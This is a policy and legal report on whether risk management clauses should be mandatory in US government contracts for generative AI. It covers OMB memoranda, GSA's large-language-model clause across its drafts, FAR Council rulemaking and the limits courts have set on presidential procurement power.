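# Risk Management Clauses in Government Contracts for Generative AI, and Whether They Should Be Mandatory

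## What is a risk management clause, and what does "mandatory" mean?

A risk management clause is a contract term that requires a vendor to identify, test for, reduce, monitor or report the risks of what it sells. Such clauses are older than AI. For example, a standard clause requires firms that ship hazardous materials to the US government to show inspectors the test data for their packaging on request. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) kept that clause in the rulebook of the General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts many other federal agencies buy through.

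Governments now want similar promises from vendors of generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) puts federal contracts for services that rely on AI at over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, with total spending up nearly 2.5 times since 2017. That fiscal year ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figure mostly predates today's generative AI products.

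People disagree about whether risk management clauses should be mandatory, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The argument is hard to follow because "mandatory" can mean at least four different things, and because the company that signs the contract often did not make the model.

### Who has signed what

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants a chatbot to help its staff answer applicants' questions. It buys subscriptions from a reseller, a firm that sells other companies' software under its own government contract. A cloud company hosts the chatbot's model under license from the frontier developer that trained it.

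The agency has a contract with the reseller, the reseller has one with the cloud company, and the cloud company has one with the developer. The agency may have no contract with the developer. Lawyers call the direct link between two contracting parties privity, and a contract generally binds only those who have it. So if the reseller promises that the model will refuse certain requests and it doesn't, the agency can complain to the reseller, but the reseller can't retrain the model and may not know how the developer tested it.

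The usual solution is flow-down, which requires the main (or "prime") contractor to copy the clause into its contracts with its suppliers, who must copy it into theirs. Every firm in the chain then owes the clause's obligations to the firm above it, although the agency still has no contract with the developer.

In 2026, while drafting a clause for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, GSA changed its mind about how far down the supply chain the clause should apply. In the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), "Contractor" meant only the firm with the direct contract. That firm was responsible for any other company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains. The June draft placed duties directly on the other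 companies as well, with a separate set for each of four roles, which the law firm Alston & Bird lists as developer, operator (the host), integrator and service provider. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's flow-down requirement would have reached firms that may not be party to the prime contract.

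*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA's final text narrowed flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data, while the prime contractor stays responsible for carrying out the clause. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." In the benefits example, the clause reaches the cloud company because it handles the agency's data. But if the cloud company runs the model on its own servers and sends nothing back to the developer, the developer may handle none of that data. The clause could well then not apply to the developer, even though it is the only firm that can change the model.

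A lack of privity can hurt the developer too. Avue Technologies licensed software to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller, Carahsoft, and later claimed that the government had broken the licence. Whitcomb Selinsky's *Avue v. HHS* reports that the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed Avue's claims for lack of privity. The law firm Wiley's *CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers* covers a more generous March 2024 decision by a federal appeals court. Under that decision, a developer that sells through a reseller may sue if it can plausibly allege a contract with the government. Both rulings concern a developer's rights against an agency, so an agency that wants rights against a developer still has to get them in writing.

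### From solicitation to signed text

A purchase starts with a solicitation, a document describing what the agency wants and setting out the clauses that will govern the contract. Vendors make offers, and the agency compares them and accepts one, which is called the award. The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign the contract, change it and end it. The head of the benefits office, who wanted the chatbot, usually has no such authority.

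Contracting officers write little of a contract's text themselves. Most of it is standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchases, and from each agency's supplement to it, such as GSA's supplement, the GSAR. Each clause comes with an instruction about when to use it, typically "insert the clause" in contracts of a given kind.

When a clause appears in the solicitation, every bidder can account for it in its price. The officer has to bargain with the vendor to add one to an existing contract. The GSAR text that Koses issued allows officers to add new clauses "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor gets something in return.

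Vendors also bring their own terms, which the GSAR calls commercial supplier agreements. These include terms of service, end-user licences and the conditions shown on screen during installation. For an AI product, they commonly list forbidden uses, limit the vendor's liability and reserve the right to update the model. They can easily conflict with the agency's requirements.

GSA's standard terms for commercial purchases resolve such conflicts with an eight-level ranking. The schedule of supplies and services ranks first, followed by a group of protective paragraphs, including one that removes vendor terms the government can't accept. The vendor's own agreement, minus those terms, ranks third. The specification, where an agency would naturally describe how the product must perform, ranks last. If an officer puts a monthly safety test only in the specification, terms of service that excuse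 the vendor from testing could therefore override it. GSA's AI clause avoids this with its own precedence rule. When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* of October 2026.

The protective paragraphs also limit what a vendor can do after the award. It may revise its terms without the government's agreement only if the change isn't material. Both parties must sign any change that alters the government's rights, raises prices or lowers the level of service. A vendor that thinks the agency has broken the terms can't cut off access unless the contract allows it. It has to keep performing while it pursues a legal claim.

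If the vendor is the one in breach, the agency has four ordinary remedies:

- Notice to cure: the contracting officer tells the vendor in writing what is wrong and gives it time to fix the problem, a step that GSA's June draft required before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring.
- Suspension of use: the agency stops using the product while the contract stays alive, which GSA's final clause allows at any time.
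- Termination for cause: the officer ends the contract because the vendor failed, and the vendor may have to pay some of the cost of removing the system.
- Exclusion from future contracts: an official debars the company for a period, for example over failures that persisted or spread across several contracts, after giving it 30 days to respond.

These fall first on whoever signed. If GSA debarred the reseller, the developer could presumably sell the same model through a different one.

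### Six kinds of term

Risk management terms for AI come in six kinds. For the benefits chatbot they might look like this:

- Documentation: the vendor supplies a fact sheet with the model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses.
- Testing: the vendor puts 500 typical benefits questions to the chatbot before launch and reports how many answers were wrong.
- Safeguards: the vendor keeps a filter running that stops the chatbot from revealing one applicant's details to another.
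- Change notice: the vendor tells the agency when it alters the model. GSA's clause allows seven calendar days for a change that materially weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance.
- Incident reporting: the vendor reports within a fixed time that someone has tricked the chatbot into leaking data. GSA's clause has a related deadline of 72 hours for telling the officer about a material violation of the clause itself.
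- Audit or access: the vendor lets the agency, or a tester the agency picks, examine records or run its own tests on the model.

These terms depend on one another. A test result describes the version that the vendor tested, so without notice of changes, the agency may not know when an update has made the result outdated. Without audit or access rights, the agency has to trust the result without checking it.

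Such terms have been rare in practice, at least in the states. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026), Kim and Kesari analysed more than a thousand AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These shares are a rough measure, since one well-drafted paragraph can be more effective than ten vague ones. But some of these contracts run for a decade or more, and missing terms can't be added unless someone reopens the contract.

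An agency that writes the term into a contract also needs people to read the change notices and incident reports, which are otherwise of little use. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues, who interviewed current and former government employees, found that federal purchasing doesn't typically provide for continuous monitoring after the award.

### How a voluntary framework becomes binding

Many proposals for standard clauses start from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting out who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk, what policies they follow and who can stop a launch. "Map" means working out the system's context, including what it is for and whom it could hurt. "Measure" means testing for the risks identified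 in mapping and tracking them over time. "Manage" means deciding which risks to tackle first, acting on them and planning for failures.

For the benefits chatbot, mapping might identify the risk that a wrong answer about a filing deadline could cost an applicant months of payments. Measuring would show how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong. To manage the risk, the agency might send all deadline questions to a human. Governing would mean deciding beforehand who can take the chatbot offline.

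A contract can require a vendor to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST itself cannot do. Once a vendor signs a clause committing it to the framework, ignoring the framework is a breach, and the ordinary contract remedies apply. The framework remains voluntary for everyone else. Kim and Kesari want states to adopt standard clauses aligned with the AI RMF for roughly this purpose.

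How much becomes binding depends on how the clause is worded. The AI RMF describes outcomes, leaves the methods to the organisation and sets no threshold for compliance. A clause requiring a vendor to "align with" it therefore gives a contracting officer very little to enforce, because almost any sincere effort could count. The officer can much more easily enforce a clause that specifies a test, a deadline and a recipient for the results, and needn't be an AI expert to notice that the results never came.

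### Four meanings of "mandatory"

A mandatory clause, in the weakest sense, is one that officials must insert. GSA's March draft includes such an order to its own staff: "The contracting officer must insert the clause". Memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) similarly bind agencies, not vendors. Few people within an agency can give such an order. Koses directed GSA's units to cancel any purchasing policy labelled "mandatory" that the agency's central policy office hadn't issued, or to keep it as optional guidance. A regional office could therefore recommend an AI safety clause to its officers but not require one.

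Even when an official must include a clause in the solicitation, they may be free to soften it if a vendor objects. In a stricter sense, a clause is mandatory only if the vendor can't negotiate it away. GSA's terms for commercial purchases identify certain paragraphs that nobody may tailor and leave the rest open to adjustment. A vendor that dislikes a fixed clause can still decline the contract. In this report, a "mandatory clause" is one that the official must include and the vendor can't negotiate away.

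Under an eligibility condition, by contrast, a developer must meet a requirement before it may receive any government contract, whatever the product, and the only penalty for falling short is that the government doesn't buy from it. Kim and Kesari propose a similar but milder condition for the states, which would make a vendor fact sheet a condition of award and renewal. In a stronger version, the agency could buy the benefits chatbot only if its developer had met a set of risk management requirements across its whole business. If the condition also covered sales through resellers, it would partly avoid the privity problem, because the officer would check the developer's status before buying and would not need a chain of promises afterwards.

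A general law applies most broadly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, whether or not they sell to governments. A developer can avoid a contract clause or an eligibility condition by giving up government sales, but doing so doesn't exempt it from a general law.

### Risk from the use and risk from the model

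Where the risk comes from partly determines which of these meanings is worth arguing for. If the agency's staff start to rely on the chatbot to decide who qualifies for a benefit, and it misapplies a rule, people can lose money they were entitled to. That harm comes from how the agency uses the model. The same model would have been harmless if staff had used it only to draft the office newsletter. OMB's category of "high-impact AI" covers such uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The agency can do a lot to reduce these risks itself by keeping a person in charge of each decision, offering appeals and testing the chatbot on its own cases.

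Now suppose the same model is good enough at finding software flaws to help someone break into a hospital's network. That risk comes from the model and exists however carefully the benefits agency behaves, because the attacker can use the version sold to the public. The developer has most of the means to reduce it, through training, filters and decisions about who gets access, while the reseller has practically none.

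Some risks come from both the model and how an agency uses it. If the agency lets its chatbot read and act on incoming email, an outsider can hide instructions in a message. The damage depends on how readily the model follows them and how much the agency has allowed it to do.

An ordinary clause works well for use risk. It can require tests on benefits questions and human review of the answers, and it needs to cover only the agency's own system. It works less well for model risk, because a developer could add safeguards to the government's copy of the model and leave every other copy unchanged. An eligibility condition that applies to the developer's whole business could cover those other copies. But an agency that wanted help with benefits questions would then be setting terms for how a company protects third parties from cyberattacks, which is much more than buyers usually ask of a seller.

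## Which federal rules bind AI vendors today, and who could bind them further?

No federal rule yet requires frontier developers to follow safety practices across their whole business as a condition of selling to the government. Existing rules differ in authority. OMB memoranda rank lowest and bind only agencies. Clauses that one agency writes for its own contracts rank next, followed by FAR clauses, which cover most of the executive branch, and then acts of Congress. Rules with more authority tend to reach more vendors and are harder to undo.

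### OMB memoranda

The current approach dates from March 2024, when the Biden administration's OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). It required minimum risk management practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB issued a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-24-18, later that year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind both memoranda in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation didn't address what agencies had already done under that order. Both memoranda stayed in force until OMB replaced them on April 3, 2025.

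Two OMB memos replaced Biden-era guidance in 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. Much of the Biden-era structure survived. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) finds that M-25-21 has elements similar to the earlier guidance but is more flexible and leaves more to each agency. A law journal article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), treats such documents as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

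OMB's director can replace a memorandum by signing a new one. Eliminating the guidance altogether would be harder, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue it, though the Act leaves most of the content to the director.

M-25-21 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a vendor can't violate it, and an applicant who loses a benefit because of a faulty chatbot can't sue under it. It affects vendors when an agency asks them for test results or puts the memo's requirements into a contract.

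For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real use, and plan for the risks. An agency with no access to the model can query it and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get results back.
- Complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must check it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
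- Monitor the AI for harmful effects and for changes after deployment.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were doing all this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

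An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific application after finding in writing that following it would, on balance, increase risks to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer can't delegate that decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. These requirements limit the use of waivers, but the second ground is broad, and the official who judges it also has the job of promoting AI within the agency. Pilots of limited size and length don't need a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies them.

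The largest gap is national security. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence work, military command and weapons but not routine business such as payroll. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices even for their other systems, although OMB encourages them to comply. Separate policies govern these uses, which include some of the government's most consequential uses of AI.

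### What M-25-22 requires in a contract

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them. It treats contract terms as follows:

| Subject | What the contract would provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data and intellectual property | Who owns what, and a permanent ban on training public or commercial AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent | Required |
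| Privacy | Compliance with privacy law when the system handles personal information | Required |
| Vendor lock-in | Protection against costly switching, such as portable data and models or transparent prices | Required |
| High-impact uses | Compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21 | Required |
| Testing and monitoring | The agency's ability to evaluate the system regularly, with the access and time to do so | Required |
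| Vendor performance | Monitoring by the vendor, standards that a new version must meet before deployment, and a return to the old version if it fails | Encouraged |
| New features | Notice before the vendor adds AI features or components | Agencies "should consider" it |

The terms are required only "where applicable", so an agency has some room to decide that one doesn't fit. Under the testing term, an agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. That data should resemble the data in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it, because a developer could otherwise tune its model to the test. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

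M-25-22 only encourages the terms that would do most to control model updates, so an agency can comply with it and still have no contractual right to return to an earlier version when an update makes the model worse. No mandatory term requires the developer to test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks.

The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or AI that a contractor happens to use for its own convenience. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests spellings, unless AI is the main reason for buying the product. FAS has found that this kind of guidance, on top of the ordinary purchasing rules, can be hard to follow. Agencies and vendors especially struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess risks.

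### A very capable model in a dull job

If the benefits agency uses the most capable model on the market to correct grammar in its staff newsletter, none of the seven practices applies, and the contract needs only the general terms on data, privacy, lock-in and monitoring. If the agency then uses the model to decide who keeps receiving a benefit, M-25-21 presumes that the use is high-impact, and all seven practices apply. They would also apply to a much weaker model used for the same decisions.

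The test for a high-impact use is whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by showing that the chatbot only helps staff find the relevant rule. Human oversight alone doesn't remove a use from the category. A footnote in M-25-22 gives the test as "the primary basis", although it cites M-25-21 for the definition. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a contracting officer who read only M-25-22 might apply the stricter test and miss some high-impact uses.

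M-25-21 comes close to addressing the risks of the model itself in one place, where its list of risk factors includes outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions". But the memorandum covers risks from agencies' own use of AI, not what other people could do with the publicly sold version.

One OMB memorandum does impose duties regardless of how a model is used. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, explains how agencies should apply the order. Since December 11, 2025, every solicitation for such a model must include contract terms on both principles. National security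 systems are exempt here too.

At a minimum, the agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model (often a "model card"), guidance for users, and a way to send the vendor feedback. It may ask for more, including test results on political bias, the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

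M-26-04 also tells agencies to label these terms as material to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Enforcement could still be weak. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its light scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies should modify "to the extent practicable". OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information available depends on the developer's willingness to help.

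M-26-04 is nonetheless a useful precedent for people who want mandatory safety terms. OMB could use the same method to require every vendor of a large language model to provide, for example, dangerous-capability test results. That would need no new legislation, but it would be fragile. M-26-04 itself lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director extends it.

### A clause from one agency

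A clause binds the vendor directly once the vendor signs. GSA's AI clause is the main example. According to Will, GSA issued it on October 1, 2026 as a class deviation, an order that lets officers depart from the standard contract text before formal rulemaking. GSA could amend or withdraw the deviation for future contracts about as quickly as it issued it. Existing contracts with the clause would keep it until the parties changed them.

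Formal rulemaking takes longer because 41 U.S.C. 1707 sets notice and comment requirements for purchasing policies and regulations that have a significant effect outside the agency or impose a significant cost or administrative burden on contractors. The agency must publish the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and take comments for at least 30 days. The rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. In urgent and compelling circumstances, an agency may put a rule into effect without first completing these steps, but the rule is then temporary and the agency must still invite comments.

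GSA incorporated some public comments before it issued the deviation, but a vendor could still argue that an order covering a whole class of AI contracts is in substance a regulation and needed the full procedure. Completing the formal rulemaking would remove most of that risk. It would also make the clause harder to repeal, because a significant amendment has to go through the same steps.

### The FAR Council

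A clause in the FAR would reach far more contracts than a GSA clause. The FAR Council (2026), which consists of OMB's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA, is responsible for the FAR. A FAR clause can bind a vendor even when the contracting officer forgets to include it, because under a 1963 decision, *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, courts read a mandatory clause into a contract if it expresses an important strand of procurement policy.

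The Council is shortening the FAR under Executive Order 14275, the White House's *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (2025), which President Trump issued in April 2025. The overhaul can keep provisions that a statute requires, and also some that no statute requires. The Conference Board's *Administration Seeks to Reform Federal Acquisition Regulation* quotes the order as allowing provisions "otherwise necessary" for simplicity, for effective purchasing, or to "protect economic or national security interests". A clause on the risks of frontier models could plausibly qualify on national security grounds.

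A FAR clause might not last, though. The White House fact sheet *Trump Restores Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (2025) raises the possibility that non-statutory provisions would expire after four years unless the government renewed them. That would remove the usual advantage of a FAR clause, which is that it stays in force until someone repeals it.

In the first phase of the overhaul, in 2025, the Council posted model deviations, which nearly all agencies adopted. It then began turning them into permanent rules. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that by September 25, 2026 the Council had started eight of 12 planned rulemakings, with no date for final rules. The September proposals allowed 30 days for comment, the minimum under section 1707. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that under the first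 proposals, clauses remain in effect until a rulemaking removes them. In existing contracts, they last until a modification removes them or the Council announces that it will no longer enforce them.

An AI clause would fit in Part 39, on information technology, or in the expanded Part 40, on security and supply chains. The FAR Council is rewriting both parts, so it could add AI terms without opening a separate project, though it would have to publish any major addition for comment. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, a related issue that some contractors and lawyers want the council to address.

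### What the President can order

The President could tell the Council to write a clause, or tell agencies to use one in the meantime. The usual legal basis is the Procurement Act of 1949. Under 40 U.S.C. 121, the President may issue policies and directives he considers necessary to carry out the Act. The Act's stated purpose is an economical and efficient system for government buying. Lawyers shorten this to "economy and efficiency", and federal appeals courts disagree about how much it allows the President to do.

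The decision most generous to the President is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, issued in 1979 by the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. It upheld President Carter's order that large contractors follow wage and price standards that were voluntary for everyone else. The court found a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between the standards and economical purchasing, because the government might pay less if contractors restrained pay and prices. The argument had an obvious weakness, since a contractor that held down wages might bid lower but could also lose good workers. The judges accepted the President's judgment anyway, but warned that they weren't giving him unlimited authority.

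*Kahn* helps advocates of an AI mandate in two ways. The pay and price standards in that case began as voluntary guidance, as the NIST AI RMF did, and an order then made them binding on contractors. The standards also applied to a contractor's pay and prices generally, not only to its government work.

Later courts were less willing to defer. In 2021 President Biden required contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, including some employees who did no government work but shared a workplace with those who did. The rationale was that fewer sick workers would make the work cheaper and more reliable. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit concluded that the mandate probably exceeded the Act, which it read as supporting project-specific requirements more readily than a sweeping public health rule. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth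 Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the government's efficiency as a buyer and gives the President no general power to make contractors run more efficiently. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with the President in 2023, but that court vacated the opinion after the mandate ended.

The courts then split over President Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. The Tenth Circuit found it probably lawful in April 2024. The Ninth Circuit then ruled in *Nebraska v. Su* that the President must be carrying out a specific provision of the Act, because its statement of purpose grants no power. The Fifth Circuit upheld the wage in February 2025, and President Trump revoked the order that March, before the Supreme Court had settled the disagreement.

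A requirement that developers test the models an agency is buying would probably survive in any of these courts, because buyers routinely specify what they want and ask for evidence that it works. The government's case would be stronger if it explained in writing how the testing relates to the purchase. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to apply contractors' anti-discrimination duties to insurers that merely sold those contractors workers' compensation cover, partly because no findings linked the requirement to what the government paid. A developer whose model reaches an agency through a reseller and a cloud company could make a similar argument.

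### Is a condition on the whole business harder to defend?

AI complicates the comparison with vaccine rules for contractors. A vaccine rule for a contractor's entire workforce covers people the government never deals with, but a frontier developer usually sells the government and the public versions of the same underlying model. If the developer tests that model for dangerous capabilities or protects its weights from theft, the government's copy benefits too. An official defending such a requirement can therefore argue, with some justification, that it concerns the product the government is buying. The argument weakens as the requirement moves further from that model. It would be difficult to use for a rule about models the developer hasn't released, or about how it treats customers of an unrelated product.

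The government must also avoid using its purchases to regulate where Congress has already set the rules. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law. The Court found that Wisconsin was punishing conduct that a federal statute already governed, and rejected the state's defence that it was only choosing its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to the President in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), blocking an executive order against contracting with firms that permanently replaced striking workers. Congress has passed no comparable general statute on frontier AI, so a contract condition on AI is less open to this objection for now.

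The Constitution adds a separate limit. Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government can't make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse them outright. In the leading recent case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had required groups receiving federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but can't use that money to control recipients' speech outside the program.

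Most testing and security requirements regulate conduct rather than speech, so they would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Requirements to publish information are more vulnerable. In 2014 President Obama ordered bidders for larger contracts to disclose their recent labour law violations, including those on private work. A federal judge in Texas blocked the disclosure rule in 2016, in part because it compelled speech, and Congress repealed the regulation in 2017. A requirement that developers disclose every AI safety incident across their business would invite the same challenge. A requirement to report confidentially to an agency about the model it uses would be easier to defend.

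Telling developers what their models may say is even riskier. Executive Order 14319 reduces that risk by covering only models the government buys. But if a separate government version is too expensive to maintain, a developer may change its public model too. A court might then have to decide whether the government had bought a product or shaped private speech.

### What Congress could settle

A statute would remove the doubt about presidential power, but not the constitutional limits. Congress has already set a condition that covers contractors' whole businesses. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms, even if the companies use it only for private customers. Repealing that rule would take another act of Congress, whereas a president can revoke an executive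 order alone. President Trump did so in January 2025 with a 1965 order that had required most contractors to take affirmative action throughout their workforces.

Two bills from the previous Congress would have required AI risk management in federal contracts. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and a House version followed in January 2024. The Act would have required agencies to use the NIST AI RMF. It also called for standard contract language requiring AI suppliers to act consistently with the framework and to give agencies enough access to data and models to test them. The Act's effect would have depended on how specific that language was.

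The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in June 2024, would have required agencies to classify the risks of their AI uses before buying and deploying a system. It would also have required contracts to include terms on data ownership, civil rights, privacy and the reporting of harmful incidents. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

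Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and neither had become law by December 2026. Any successor still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse too. Neither bill would have made eligibility depend on a developer's conduct across its whole business. Congress has gone further on security for one buyer, the Defense Department. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to write them into its contracting rules.

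## What does the federal contract clause for large language models require?

GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial ...", is mainly about data. It has fewer terms on the risks of the model itself. The vendor must report changes that weaken a model's guardrails, try to give the agency time to evaluate a replacement model, and help the agency run its own tests. The agency can stop using the model at any time. But the clause doesn't require the vendor to test for dangerous capabilities or run a risk management programme, and several of its other duties only require the vendor to make an effort.

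### How GSA wrote it

GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026, and wanted to add it quickly to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts that federal agencies can order from at pre-agreed prices and terms. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to every new and existing Schedule contract through a "mass modification", which sends the same amendment to all contractors. Contractors would have had 60 days to accept it. Contracting officers can grant exceptions but often refuse, so most vendors would have had little chance to negotiate.

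Industry at first had two weeks to comment on the draft. GSA (2026) later set a deadline of April 3 and said it would consider comments but not formally respond to them. After heavy criticism, it rewrote the draft and published the new version in the Federal Register on June 17. GSA asked for feedback in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) before deciding whether to use a class deviation, formal rulemaking or both. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

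GSA chose the deviation first. It announced the clause on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The June notice gave the public 47 days to comment, more than 41 U.S.C. 1707 requires. But GSA then changed the text substantially and put it into effect three weeks after announcing it, which strengthens the argument that the clause needed the full rulemaking procedure.

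Formal rulemaking had not begun by November 27, when Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, examined the final text for private buyers who might want to copy it. GSA set November 6 as the date for Refresh 34, the Schedule update that would include the clause. The clause is also meant for GSA's other government-wide contracts, such as OASIS+ for professional services, as Alston & Bird noted of the June draft. An agency that buys a chatbot under its own contract, outside GSA's system, doesn't have to use the clause. Under an April memo from GSA (2026), contracting officers decide whether to add new GSAR text to existing contracts.

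### The three versions

The March column below follows GSA's own draft. The June column uses *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), Crowell & Moring, and PubKGroup. The last column uses *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Will, Zava and Wiley).

| Subject | March draft | Notable in the June draft | Final clause |
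|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI system, including one the contractor uses to do the work | Only large language models that process government data, with exceptions for embedded products and incidental features | Language-model products that the government buys and uses with its data, including document and productivity tools |
| Flow-down | Prime contractor answers for every other provider | Separate duties for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
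| Documentation | Existing documents on request, consistent with the NIST AI RMF | Vendor may withhold trade secrets | On request, including how the vendor tests for "unbiased AI principles" |
| Human oversight | A way to intervene, and a summary of the system's steps | | A summary of the steps that the system records |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours of discovering a security incident, then daily updates | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
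| Weakened guardrails | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | | Notice within seven days of identifying the change |
| Successor models | Reasonable effort to give 30 days' access to a major version, 15 to a minor one | | The same, with a lighter duty when a third party retires the model |
| Government testing | At any time, on undisclosed benchmarks; vendor must supply tools | Benchmarks may stay undisclosed | On the government's own benchmarks; vendor uses best efforts to supply tools |
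| "Unbiased AI" | Commercial efforts to follow listed principles | Principles remain | No list; reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign and open models | American AI only | "Maximize" use of US models; assess foreign control | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
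| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap, if it breached the "unbiased AI" terms | Contracting officer sets a cap; vendor gets notice and a chance to fix the breach | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause is self-deleting. Even when it is included in a contract, it has no effect if the contractor uses a language model only on its internal systems, or if the government neither requires nor uses the product's language-model features. It would generally not apply to a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot. The March draft would have covered that chatbot if the consultant used it to perform the contract.

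### What commenters objected to

The March draft copied the "unbiased AI principles" of Executive Order 14319 (truthfulness and ideological neutrality) into the contract. By summer, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were objecting to these principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that firms that assemble AI products from other companies' models can't guarantee that those models are neutral or force their developers to disclose how they work.

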